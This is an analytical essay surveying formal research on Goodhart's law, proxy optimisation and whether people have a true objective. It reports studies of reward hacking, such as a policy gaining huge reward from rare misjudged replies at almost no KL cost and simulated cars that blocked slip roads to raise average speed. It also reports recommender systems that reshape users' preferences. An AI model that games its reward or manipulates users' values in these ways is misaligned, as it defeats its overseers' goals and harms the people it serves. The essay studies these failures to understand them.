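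If luck moves a school's mark by only a couple of points, the schools at the top of the table will still be good ones, because some quality and some luck is a more likely way to get there than an enormous amount of luck. Suppose that one school in a thousand gets hold of the answers, which adds 50 points. Those schools will fill the top thousandth of the table, and they will be about average, since any school might have got the answers. Choosing from the top tenth still finds better schools, but choosing from the top thousandth is no better than picking at random. Being even stricter would help again, because these schools all gained the same 50 points, so the better ones among them tend to rank higher. If the distribution of luck has a heavy enough tail, being stricter doesn't help, because a few schools will have gained far more than 50 points and will take the top places.

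El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several such cases, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed, the result is the benign case, in which choosing higher scorers keeps helping. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, V rises and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution, V rises and then falls back to its value without selection. In their calculations, this happened even when the typical error was only 1/256 the size of the typical variation in the goal. When goal and error both follow power laws, U is an excellent guide at the top if the goal has the heavier tail, but a harmful one if the error's tail is much heavier. The harm can be hard to anticipate, and in one example it began only when selecting about the top one in four million.

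So a good track record is little guide to how strictly one can safely select on a measure. Suppose a measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rules, one could select the top one in fifty billion and still expect the measure to help if the errors are normally distributed, but one should be wary of selecting more strictly than the top 14% if the errors have thick tails.

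*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, selecting ever harder on U brings V back to its original average. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, V grows without limit. "Catastrophic" refers to the first case. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that V can't end up any lower as long as error and goal are independent. So these theorems support a mild version of the decline claim, in which V loses only what it had gained.

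Kwa and colleagues also studied the common practice of penalising a language model during training for straying from a reference policy, a known and acceptable way of behaving. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. For example, a worthless reply might get a reward of 1,000,000 by mistake, and the reference policy might give that reply once in a billion times. A new policy that gives it once in 100,000 times would raise the average reward by 10, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0001. The other 99,999 in every 100,000 replies would be as good or bad as before. With heavy-tailed errors, then, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty and no improvement in V.

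They then looked for such errors in two small open reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. The rewards appeared mostly light-tailed. But earlier experiments had found that training too hard against reward models does make results worse, and Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors in practice are not independent of V.

The result depends heavily on the error being independent of V. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is exact whenever V is more than one standard deviation from its average, and noisy only in between. With the noise removed at the extremes, the result no longer holds, because a true V of 10 is far rarer than a V near 1 with a large error on top. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore outcomes of ordinary quality, and V stops growing however hard one selects. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where large errors tend to come with low values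 of V, and selection then drives V down to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another in which V falls without limit. The decline that people fear therefore requires the errors to be largest where the outcomes are bad.

### Where the expectation of decline comes from

To use any of these results, we have to know something about the tail of V. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance which case applies to a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. It also argues that the harmful case is a plausible default, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. These two arguments are consistent only if people know something about V that they can't write down as a formula, at least that the neglected dimensions matter and that things can go badly wrong along them.

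El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest what that knowledge might be. If the measure U never takes extremely high values, a huge error, with U far above V, can occur only where V is extremely low. The danger then depends mainly on whether V can fall further than it can rise. They call this speculative, because goal and error would no longer be independent. But most people would probably agree that the worst futures they can imagine are further in value from the present than the best ones are.

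People also have views about how different goods combine. Suppose a country divides 12 units of effort equally between health, education and freedom, and then moves everything into health. V falls from 4 to 0 if it is the smallest of the three amounts, but rises from 4 to 12 if it is the largest. Armstrong remarks that an objective of the second kind would be compatible with most simple proxies, but few people would accept it as a description of what they want for their country.

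Someone who fears Goodhart's law is therefore relying on beliefs about value: that more of one good thing doesn't make up for losing another, that there is more to lose than to gain, or that the best outcomes are the hardest to reach. They can't have learned this from U, which is the same number whether the true objective is V or V′. They can't have learned it from V either, because nobody has written V down. They seem to get it by considering particular outcomes, such as a world with friendship and no fun, and judging them bad. Those judgments already use a standard of comparison, but it isn't yet clear how much of V they can establish.

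## How much do the theorems assume about the true objective?

People can be sure that one outcome is worse than another without being able to write down the true objective, V. So it matters how much the formal results about Goodhart's law assume about V. Someone with only a few firm judgments can do little with a theorem that needs the sizes of differences in V, but may be able to use one that needs only a rough ranking. The published results differ widely in how much they assume, and a central step in one of them doesn't use V at all.

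### Reward functions that disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls two reward functions *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected reward under one function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise they are *unhackable*. Whether two reward functions are hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are available.

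Suppose a head teacher is choosing between two timetables. The drilling timetable produces an average mark of 80 and an education worth 50 points, and the balanced one produces 70 and 60. If marks are the proxy and education is the true reward, the two functions are hackable, because switching from balanced to drilling raises marks by ten and lowers education by ten. They are still hackable if education is the proxy and marks are the true reward, because switching back raises education by ten and lowers marks by ten. The owner of a cramming college whose customers pay only for marks could therefore use the same figures to accuse a teacher who adds art lessons of reward hacking.

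Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry counter-intuitive, because they set out to study a proxy and a true reward. They considered looking only at sequences of policies along which the proxy keeps rising, but any hackable pair already provides such a sequence, so the restriction makes no difference. They also define a one-way relation, *simplification*, in which one function treats as equal some policies that the other ranks, but never reverses a ranking. This relation identifies which function is coarser, but someone who knows what the functions are for still has to specify which one is the true reward.

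*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to models that predict how an environment will respond to actions. Two such models are exploitable if, for a fixed reward function, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This definition is just as symmetric, but here one of the two models is the environment's real behaviour, which an engineer can learn about by trying out the policies. If a simulator and a test track give different answers about which of two cars stops sooner, an engineer would trust the track, but no similar test can show whether marks or education is the true reward.

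The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. It covers the set of all stationary policies, which choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the policies in the same order. The paper's abstract gives a looser version, in which one of the two functions must be constant. This leaves out the case where neither is constant but both rank the policies identically.

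One of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot, helps show why the result is so strict. The true reward is one point each for a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. The proxy gives the same points for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of the rooms it counts, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. But suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning only the attic if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. This plan has an expected score of 0.5 on both functions. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two functions rank these plans in opposite orders, so they are hackable.

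A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the weights for two reward functions differ in more than scale and a constant, some small change in these frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. Small changes are always possible when a policy's probabilities can be adjusted. Skalse and colleagues prove that the conflict remains even among only the policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small changes.

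A finite list of policies can help, as it did for the robot without a coin. Skalse and colleagues state that for any reward function and any finite list containing two policies that behave differently, some other non-constant function is unhackable with the first but ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a slip in this theorem, which fails when the list has only two policies. Two non-constant functions then either agree about which policy is better, and so rank them identically, or disagree, and so are hackable. The theorem holds if the policies' frequencies of states and actions don't all lie on one straight line.

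The theorem does not show that optimising a hackable proxy does harm. Suppose the proxy gives the robot one point for the attic, one for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. This proxy is also hackable if the set of policies includes suitable random ones. But a robot that maximises it will clean all three rooms, which is also the best plan under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They add that some disagreements between reward functions hardly matter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty.

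Because the theorem compares expected rewards, V must also do more than rank outcomes. Suppose a pupil's year can be bad, fair or good. A guaranteed fair year is better than an even chance of a good or bad one only if its value is more than halfway from bad to good. V must specify whether it is, although V's zero point and unit don't matter.

### Worse than what?

To say that a policy does harm, we need a level of true reward to compare it with. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) take that level from a reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. They count a function as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations that arise under the reference policy. This excludes, for example, the true reward multiplied by −1, which would do harm if maximised but was never a reasonable proxy. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and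 getting a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the roads with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total time spent commuting, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars imitate people, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway flowed freely, while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,400.

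Under this definition, swapping the two functions can change whether something counts as reward hacking. Suppose the head teacher's reference policy is the balanced timetable. Maximising marks leads to drilling, and education falls from 60 to 50, so this is reward hacking. If education is the proxy instead, maximising it means keeping the balanced timetable, and marks stay at 70, so this is not reward hacking. The definition therefore treats the proxy and the true reward differently, but the head teacher still has to say which is which.

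Laidlaw and colleagues use the definition to prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. The guarantee also uses χ² (chi-squared), a measure of how much more often the new policy gets into situations that were rare under the old one. Then

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

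Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by three standard deviations. If χ² is 16, √((1 − r²)χ²) is 2.4, so V must have risen by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If χ² is 36, the square root is 3.6, and the theorem allows V to have fallen by as much as 0.75 standard deviations.

Using this result requires estimating the correlation r, which means scoring some situations by V. Ranking them wouldn't be enough, because a correlation depends on how large the differences in V are. This is still a fairly modest demand, because the situations arise under the reference policy, and people probably judge familiar situations better than strange ones. But a small sample could easily miss a rare disaster that would change the correlation.

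A policy that does worse than the reference policy may still do some good. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that Laidlaw and colleagues leave the choice of reference policy open, so it could be an excellent one. They also object that a single comparison doesn't measure degree, since a policy counts as hacking whether it falls just short of the reference or far short. They object to the definition of Skalse and colleagues because knowing that a proxy is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the policy it leads to is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The same objection applies to a definition used by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, who call a proxy misspecified if its best policy falls short of the true optimum.

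Marklund and colleagues use two reference values. The *baseline value* is what people can expect if nobody deploys the AI system, and anything below it is harmful. The *orthogonal value* is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with what they want. In the game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks, this might mean filling the world with blocks at random. A player who had spent years building a city would lose it, but that is still far better than what a malicious system could do, such as building a city of giant spiders for a player who is terrified of spiders.

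A result counts as more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. In a simple example, an agent moves around a grid with one place to seek and another to avoid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a system that achieved 3.9 would leave people with half the value they could have expected without it.

This scale is more useful than the distance from perfection, but its assumptions about V are strong. Marklund and colleagues allow the designer to be uncertain about the true reward, which they represent as a probability distribution over reward functions. But they attribute all of this uncertainty to lack of time and effort, and assume that the designer could in principle write out their preferences as a computer program, so on their view V exists but hasn't been written down.

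### When a proxy leaves things out

Unlike these definitions, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why a proxy would conflict with V. It derives the conflict from limited resources and a proxy that leaves out some goods. In its model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as health or beauty, and V rises with every feature. Each feature has a minimum value. A cost function, which also rises with every feature, determines which states are feasible. The proxy, U, depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. A robot then moves through feasible states until U is as high as possible.

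Their example is a website that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The highest possible V is 20, with each feature at 5. Suppose the site begins with 2, 4, 6 and 6, so V is 18, and that no feature can go below zero. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so their proxy is revenue plus quality. The squares add up to only 92 at the start, so the robot can first increase revenue without reducing anything else, and V rises. But it ends with revenue and quality at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero, which gives a V of about 14.1.

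If the robot settles down at all, every feature that the proxy leaves out must end at its floor. Suppose the robot had settled in a state with a diversity of 1. It could cut diversity to 0.5, which would free 0.75 of the budget of 100, and use that to raise revenue. The proxy would rise, so the robot had not yet maximised it. The same argument works for any other feature that the proxy leaves out.

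V doesn't appear in this proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result isn't surprising and that the final state may not be suboptimal. Neth adds that V needn't rise with the features, and a feature could be something nobody cares about. If the list of features included pot plants in the website's offices, and pot plants cost money, the robot would get rid of those too. People who disagree completely about what is good could still agree that this part of the model is true, as they could with Goodhart's own claim about regularities. Concluding that the final state is bad requires a further premise about V.

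Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the floors for now, the condition is that for any level of V, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have V at least that high is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either breaking the resource constraint or pushing V below that level.

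In Neth's two-goods example, applied to the school, V is tested skills (x) plus off-test skills (y), U is x alone, and 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can be at most 20. If the level is set at V = 0, the highest x among the allowed states that reach it is about 4.318, with y at about −4.318. The school can raise x slightly more, up to a limit of about 4.322, by reducing y further. So if nothing stops y from falling, a school that keeps raising x will pass 4.318, and V will be negative from then on.

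The same reasoning works for any level of V. If the floor for y is −10, the school ends with a V of about −5.7, and if the floor is −100, it ends with about −95.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when the same is true of every incomplete proxy. That is, for any level of V and any feature the proxy leaves out, a low enough floor for that feature guarantees that maximising the proxy will push V to that level or below.

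They also give conditions that guarantee Compactness. V and the cost must each be a sum of separate contributions from the features. A little more of any feature must always add at least some minimum to the cost, and the value it adds relative to that cost must fall towards zero as the feature increases. This last condition is a version of the belief in diminishing returns that Armstrong offered as a reason for caution. The remedy they suggest, revising the proxy as the world changes, requires the designer to know how much a little more of each feature would add to V.

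### Too weak and too strong

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak to explain why maximising a proxy does harm. If y can't go below zero, maximising U leaves the school with a V of about 4.25. That is a loss if x and y both started at 3, but a gain if both started at 2.

Compactness holds in both cases, since it doesn't depend on where the school starts. The school that began at (2, 2) gains because y soon reaches its floor. If the floor were slightly below −0.26, the same school would lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove only that some floor is low enough to make the proxy harmful, and the real floor may not be that low.

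Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it fails for any V that has a lower limit. If V can never go below −50, for example, the set of affordable states with a V of at least −50 contains every affordable state. If we ignore the floors, that set is unbounded, because one can always reduce a feature further and save money, so Compactness fails.

Compactness can fail even when the choice stays the same. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x + y)</sup>), which puts every value of V between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The best state still has x and y at about 3.32, and maximising U still moves a school from (3, 3) to a worse state. But the new V has a lower limit, so Compactness fails. It seems wrong that a school should escape the problem just because there is a limit to how bad an education can be. Neth adds that utility functions without limits cause problems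 for decisions under uncertainty, which gives independent reason to reject them.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. *Minimal Balance* says that in every feasible state where V is highest, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. The school example meets this condition, since y is 3.32 in the best state. Maximising U drives y to zero, so it can't reach that state. Minimal Balance therefore makes the shortfall claim strict, meaning that maximising U yields less V than maximising V would. But it doesn't show that the school gets worse than it was at the start, and the school that began at (2, 2) doesn't get worse.

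One can argue for Minimal Balance by imagining the features as people dividing a fixed sum. The proxy represents only some of them, and a good settlement would hardly leave the others with nothing. This argument is plausible when every feature matters a good deal, but the condition can still fail. Suppose off-test skills take eight times the resources to teach and count for half as much as tested ones. The best plan is then to put nothing into them, so Minimal Balance fails even though Compactness holds, and a school that maximised test skills alone would lose nothing.

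*Actual Balance* requires that some feature the proxy leaves out is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. The condition holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, because V is at most 4.25 in any feasible state without off-test skills. It fails at (2, 2), where V is only 4. When it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they are now, which is the decline claim.

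Neth gives the more realistic example of a university department that tries to publish as many papers as possible. It might do better research overall by publishing twice as many papers that are each slightly less significant. But if its members publish trivial variations on one result, no number of papers will make the department better than it is today. Actual Balance allows the first trade to be an improvement, but not the second. It expresses the cautious view that there is probably some reason for the way things are, and that people shouldn't change everything when they can't measure everything that matters.

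The argument doesn't establish when V will decline. V may fall at once or rise for a long time first. Actual Balance also contains most of the conclusion already. The model shows that the feature will end up at its floor, but the condition is what makes any such state worse than the present. The theorem doesn't explain why it is worse.

### What each condition needs from V

Neth's more interesting results show that these conditions depend on little of V. Each of the last four columns of the table assigns numbers to the same four states.

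| State (x, y) | V | 2V + 10 | Squeezed V | Reshuffled V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 23.29 | 0.9987 | 10 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 22 | 0.9975 | 1 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 18.50 | 0.9859 | 7 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 18 | 0.9820 | 5 |

The third column changes only the zero point and the unit of V. Neth proves that if Compactness holds for V, it holds after any change of this kind. It can fail after the squeezing in the fourth column, which keeps the order of the states but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between their values. So anyone who relies on Compactness has to believe that these gaps have definite relative sizes.

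Actual Balance depends only on how the objective ranks the states, so a person who uses it needs to say which states are better, but not by how much. For a school starting at (3, 3), the condition holds in the second, third and fourth columns, because the present state has a higher number than (4.25, 0) or any other state without off-test skills. It fails in the last column, which reverses this order by giving the present state a 1 and (4.25, 0) a 7.

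The order doesn't even have to be complete. Actual Balance only compares the present with the states in which one feature is at its floor. A parent might not know whether more music would be better than more sport, or how either compares with smaller classes. The argument still works as long as the parent is sure that the school is better now than it would be with no off-test skills at all, whatever else it offered. This suits people as Manheim describes them, with conflicting goals and no settled way to weigh them, much better than a theorem about amounts of V does.

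Minimal Balance still holds after the reshuffling in the last column, because that column still gives the highest number to (3.32, 3.32). It requires only that there be a best state. Neth regards this as a modest requirement, since one doesn't have to rank the other states. In practice it may be harder to meet than a partial ranking. Few parents could describe the best possible school, though many could name ten changes that would ruin one. If their rankings have enough gaps, there may be no best school, only several that no other school ranks above.

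Measuring how bad a proxy is, and not only whether it is bad, again requires knowing V up to the choice of zero point and unit. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the highest possible V minus the V reached by maximising the proxy. Here it is about 2.40. *Actual proxy loss* is the V of the starting point minus the V reached by maximising the proxy. It is about 1.75 for the school that began at (3, 3) and about −0.25, a gain, for the one that began at (2, 2). On the scale in the third column all three figures double, and squeezing V changes their proportions as well.

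These losses can help with a practical decision. Suppose that working out what a good education is, and then providing it, would take 1 point off the school's V. That is less than the ideal loss of 2.40, so the school would do better this way than by maximising marks, with a V of 5.64 rather than 4.25. If the reduction were 3 points, maximising marks would be better. But with a reduction of 1 point, the school that began at (3, 3) does best by staying where it is, since its V is already 6.

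### How much of the circle is left?

These results weaken one part of nostalgebraist's argument. To show that chasing marks makes a school worse, the critic seemed to need another function, which would be open to the same objection as marks. Actual Balance shows that the critic can use a set of comparisons instead. The head teacher can agree that the school is better now than it would be if it taught only test skills, without accepting that the one true target is to maximize some number.

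These comparisons can show that something has gone wrong, even though they are too crude to use as targets. If a city ordered its schools never to let off-test skills reach their floor, a school could comply by holding one art lesson a year. The argument avoids this Goodhart problem because it uses the comparisons only to judge the present against certain other states, and nobody has to maximise them.

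Someone still has to make the comparisons, which are harder than the simple examples suggest. Actual Balance covers every feasible state in which the neglected feature is at its minimum, including states unlike anything people have seen. A parent who is sure how to judge ordinary schools without art or friendship might hesitate over such a school if its pupils had test skills far beyond those of any child alive today. The argument needs only a comparison between the present and the state that the proxy leads to. But that state is likely to be the strangest of all, and judging it means deciding the question in dispute.

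People may also supply opposite comparisons. In the school example, Armstrong's mirror-image objective, 2U − V, equals x − y, which would suit someone who thinks that off-test skills do harm. That person values the school at (3, 3) at 0 and the one at (4.25, 0) at 4.25. Actual Balance fails, and maximising marks is a good plan. The proof that y will fall to zero is the same for this person as for someone who values V, and they disagree only about whether that fall is bad.

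## Do people have a true objective that a proxy could miss?

The theorems can show that a proxy has failed somebody only if that person has a true objective, V, or something else that can take its place. In a 2021 series of LessWrong posts on Goodhart's law, Charlie Steiner argues that nobody has a true objective.

Steiner had meant to write about AI designs that avoid Goodhart's law, but came to think that this framing led to nonsense. The usual argument assumes that V is what people really want and that any function a system pursues will differ from V, which implies that every design is doomed. Steiner objects to the assumption that V exists to be found. A human being is a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and no part of the brain stores a number for each possible state of the universe. Anyone who attributes values to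 a person therefore has to infer them, and the result depends on the method they use.

### Reading values off a person

A researcher who tries to write down what Maria, a smoker, wants must first decide what counts as Maria. Her craving for nicotine might be one of her desires, or it might be something that happens to her, like a toothache. The result also depends on whether the researcher observes her at a party or in a doctor's waiting room. If she swears every morning that she will quit and buys a packet every evening, the researcher needs a rule for resolving the conflict, such as trusting the calmer Maria or the more frequent one. Finally, the researcher must extend the answer to situations Maria has never faced, such as a world where cigarettes are harmless. Steiner holds that no way of making these choices is privileged, and that different choices can give very different results. Two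 careful researchers might disagree about whether an evening cigarette is a small pleasure for Maria or a defeat.

One commenter did not see it as a big problem that preferences vary with circumstances. If people prefer apples in one environment and Doritos in another, an AI system can check which environment they are in before choosing their food, provided they also have consistent preferences about which environment to be in. Steiner replied that people are not consistent even within a single environment. Dividing a life into smaller situations helps only if people behave like utility maximisers at some level, and Steiner doubts that they do.

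Another commenter objected that all this shows only that a good V is hard to infer, not that none exists. That seems right. Steiner answered that the real target was the habit of grading an AI system against a unique set of true values. But if Maria has a V, and two researchers make different but reasonable choices about her, at least one of them must be wrong about it. Those who believe in V then have to explain which fact about Maria makes that researcher wrong, and it is hard to say.

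The same commenter suggested that warnings about AI don't need V to exist. A proof that something is impossible can assume the conditions most favorable to success. If proxies go wrong even when there is a definite V to aim at, designers will hardly do better without one. This is a good reason to keep V in the theorems, but it leaves unclear what "go wrong" means for people who have no V.

### Four explanations of one habit

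Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the inference problem mathematically. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer has to work out both parts from the actions alone. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

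Suppose Tom sets his alarm for six every evening and presses snooze every morning. Most people would say he wants to get up early but is weak-willed at six o'clock. Three odder explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. In each, leaving the alarm off and getting up on time both have a reward of zero.

| Explanation | Reward for setting the alarm | Reward for snoozing | How Tom chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
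| Rational | 1 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards |

What a robot should do to help Tom depends on which explanation is right. On the ordinary explanation, it should put the clock on the far side of the room. If Tom is rational, it should let him snooze. If he is anti-rational, it should confiscate the clock and pull him out of bed. If he has no preferences, nothing it does will make him better or worse off.

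Watching Tom for longer won't settle the matter, because the explanations all predict the same behaviour. Asking him won't either, unless we assume that he mostly means what he says. If he says at lunch that he wishes he had got up, that is one more action, and the anti-rational Tom gets a reward of −1 for it. For any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The robot can't play safe either, because whatever it does, its result will fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function compatible with Tom's behaviour.

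When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A full explanation of Tom determines what he does, so a program that contains one needs only a little more code to print a list of his actions. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the list itself. Each of the three odd explanations is just the list plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever is on the list, and take the action with the highest reward". They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

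The ordinary explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify that Tom acts on his real wishes in the evening and lapses in the morning. Reversing the sign of the rewards, and reversing the planner to match, gives another explanation of about the same length, in which Tom wants to sleep late, acts against that wish every evening, and does what he wants in the morning by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with evidence that human error is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias must specify its size for each product. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when the order of the questions changes.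 Even the proven part holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

This doesn't show that Tom has no V. The argument starts by giving him a reward function and then shows that an observer can't recover it from his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people who set alarms usually want to wake up.

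*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes the more systematic assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. On this view, an observer should give more weight to what Tom decides after some thought than to what he does half asleep. The assumption also makes an anti-rational Tom unlikely, because he would have to put effort into finding the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the related idea that biases were once the best use of limited thinking in our ancestors' environments. They objected that it seems extremely hard to apply and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The newer proposal need not refer to ancestors, but it is still an assumption about Tom that nobody could have inferred from his behaviour.

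### When the standard moves

Even a person with a definite V today may have a different one next year, and an AI system may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one +100.

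Suppose the system shows him ten. The original Bob would score the whole episode at −1,000 and the converted Bob at +1,000. Bob's scores at each moment, −100 once and +100 nine times, add up to +800. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to using the moment-by-moment total, which rewards a system for converting Bob. Keeping to the preferences he had at the start would not always be safer, because if he was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would go on showing him conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have questioned.

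Most people will trust the original Bob over the converted one. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob hates his first piano lesson, but it turns him into someone who loves the next nine. Few people would say the teacher had wronged him. People judge the two cases differently because of facts the numbers leave out, such as whether anyone deceived Bob and whether he could have stopped.

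Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for cases where preferences change. Each definition either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that in many settings only doing nothing counts as optimal. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful about building acceptable assistants, because people manage to help one another without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should take priority.

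A proxy can also change the standard people judge it by, even without an AI system. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple with fitness trackers who, on a long-planned European holiday with friends, refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where people adopt a simplified value from outside, often a metric, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own lives. In the usual Goodhart story, the measure goes up and people are disappointed, but this couple may not be disappointed at all. Nguyen says that captured people can be wholehearted and energised, and that many of them bought the tracker hoping it would change what motivated them.

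If the couple now care most about steps, a holiday with many steps and no opera was a success by their present standard. One could instead judge it by their earlier standard, which presumably gave more weight to art and friendship. But then one would also have to condemn changes that hardly anyone regrets, such as a child growing out of cartoons. This approach also fails for people who had no settled standard before the metric arrived. Nguyen reports research on American law schools, which used to advertise different missions, so that choosing between them made applicants ask what they wanted from a legal career. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants seemed to want only the highest-ranked one that would take them. Many of them had no earlier standard by which to judge that choice.

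Nguyen's own account of the harm doesn't depend on choosing a date. It draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out values and learn from how life goes under them, with interest and enjoyment as good signs and boredom as a bad one. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, aiming for ever higher grades of difficulty led to exhaustion and dread, while aiming for elegant movement made climbing a pleasure. Institutions can't let each person adjust a metric this way, because they need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. People who adopt such a metric unchanged therefore give up a way of finding out whether it suits them.

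This is a convincing reason to expect captured values to fit people badly, but it relies on a standard of its own, which Nguyen describes as flourishing or, more modestly, as an emotionally richer life. A person who thrives on counting steps may do well by that standard. Nguyen accepts that capture isn't always wrong and wants people to see what they lose by it.

The loss is easiest to establish when people still hold their original value. Nguyen describes academics who would still say that they care about truth and understanding, but who judge each article they write by its citations. They can see the failure by their own standard if they apply it. People who use a step counter sensibly do this regularly, by asking after a few months whether they feel any healthier.

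### Would a better-informed self settle it?

The best candidate for V is probably what a person would want after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through. This doesn't require V to be stored in the brain today, and it allows Bob, the couple and the law students to be mistaken about their own good. It also fits how people who regret a choice say they would have chosen differently had they known.

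The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had been inclined towards this view, agrees in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that it works well for simple errors of fact. For example, a man who wants his new puppy to be happy would stop wanting this if he learned that it was an unconscious robot. But the method also has to turn a person's conflicting wishes into a consistent set of values, and there are many ways of doing that.

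Suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her idealised self has read everything, that self is an egoist, and her true objective is selfish. Before reading the book, she might reasonably regard it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would regard it as a revelation. The order of reading may matter too, since a book that converts her at twenty might have no effect on her at forty.

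Holding complete information would also require a mind far larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms that Carlsmith would understand. It isn't clear that the present Carlsmith should defer to this being.

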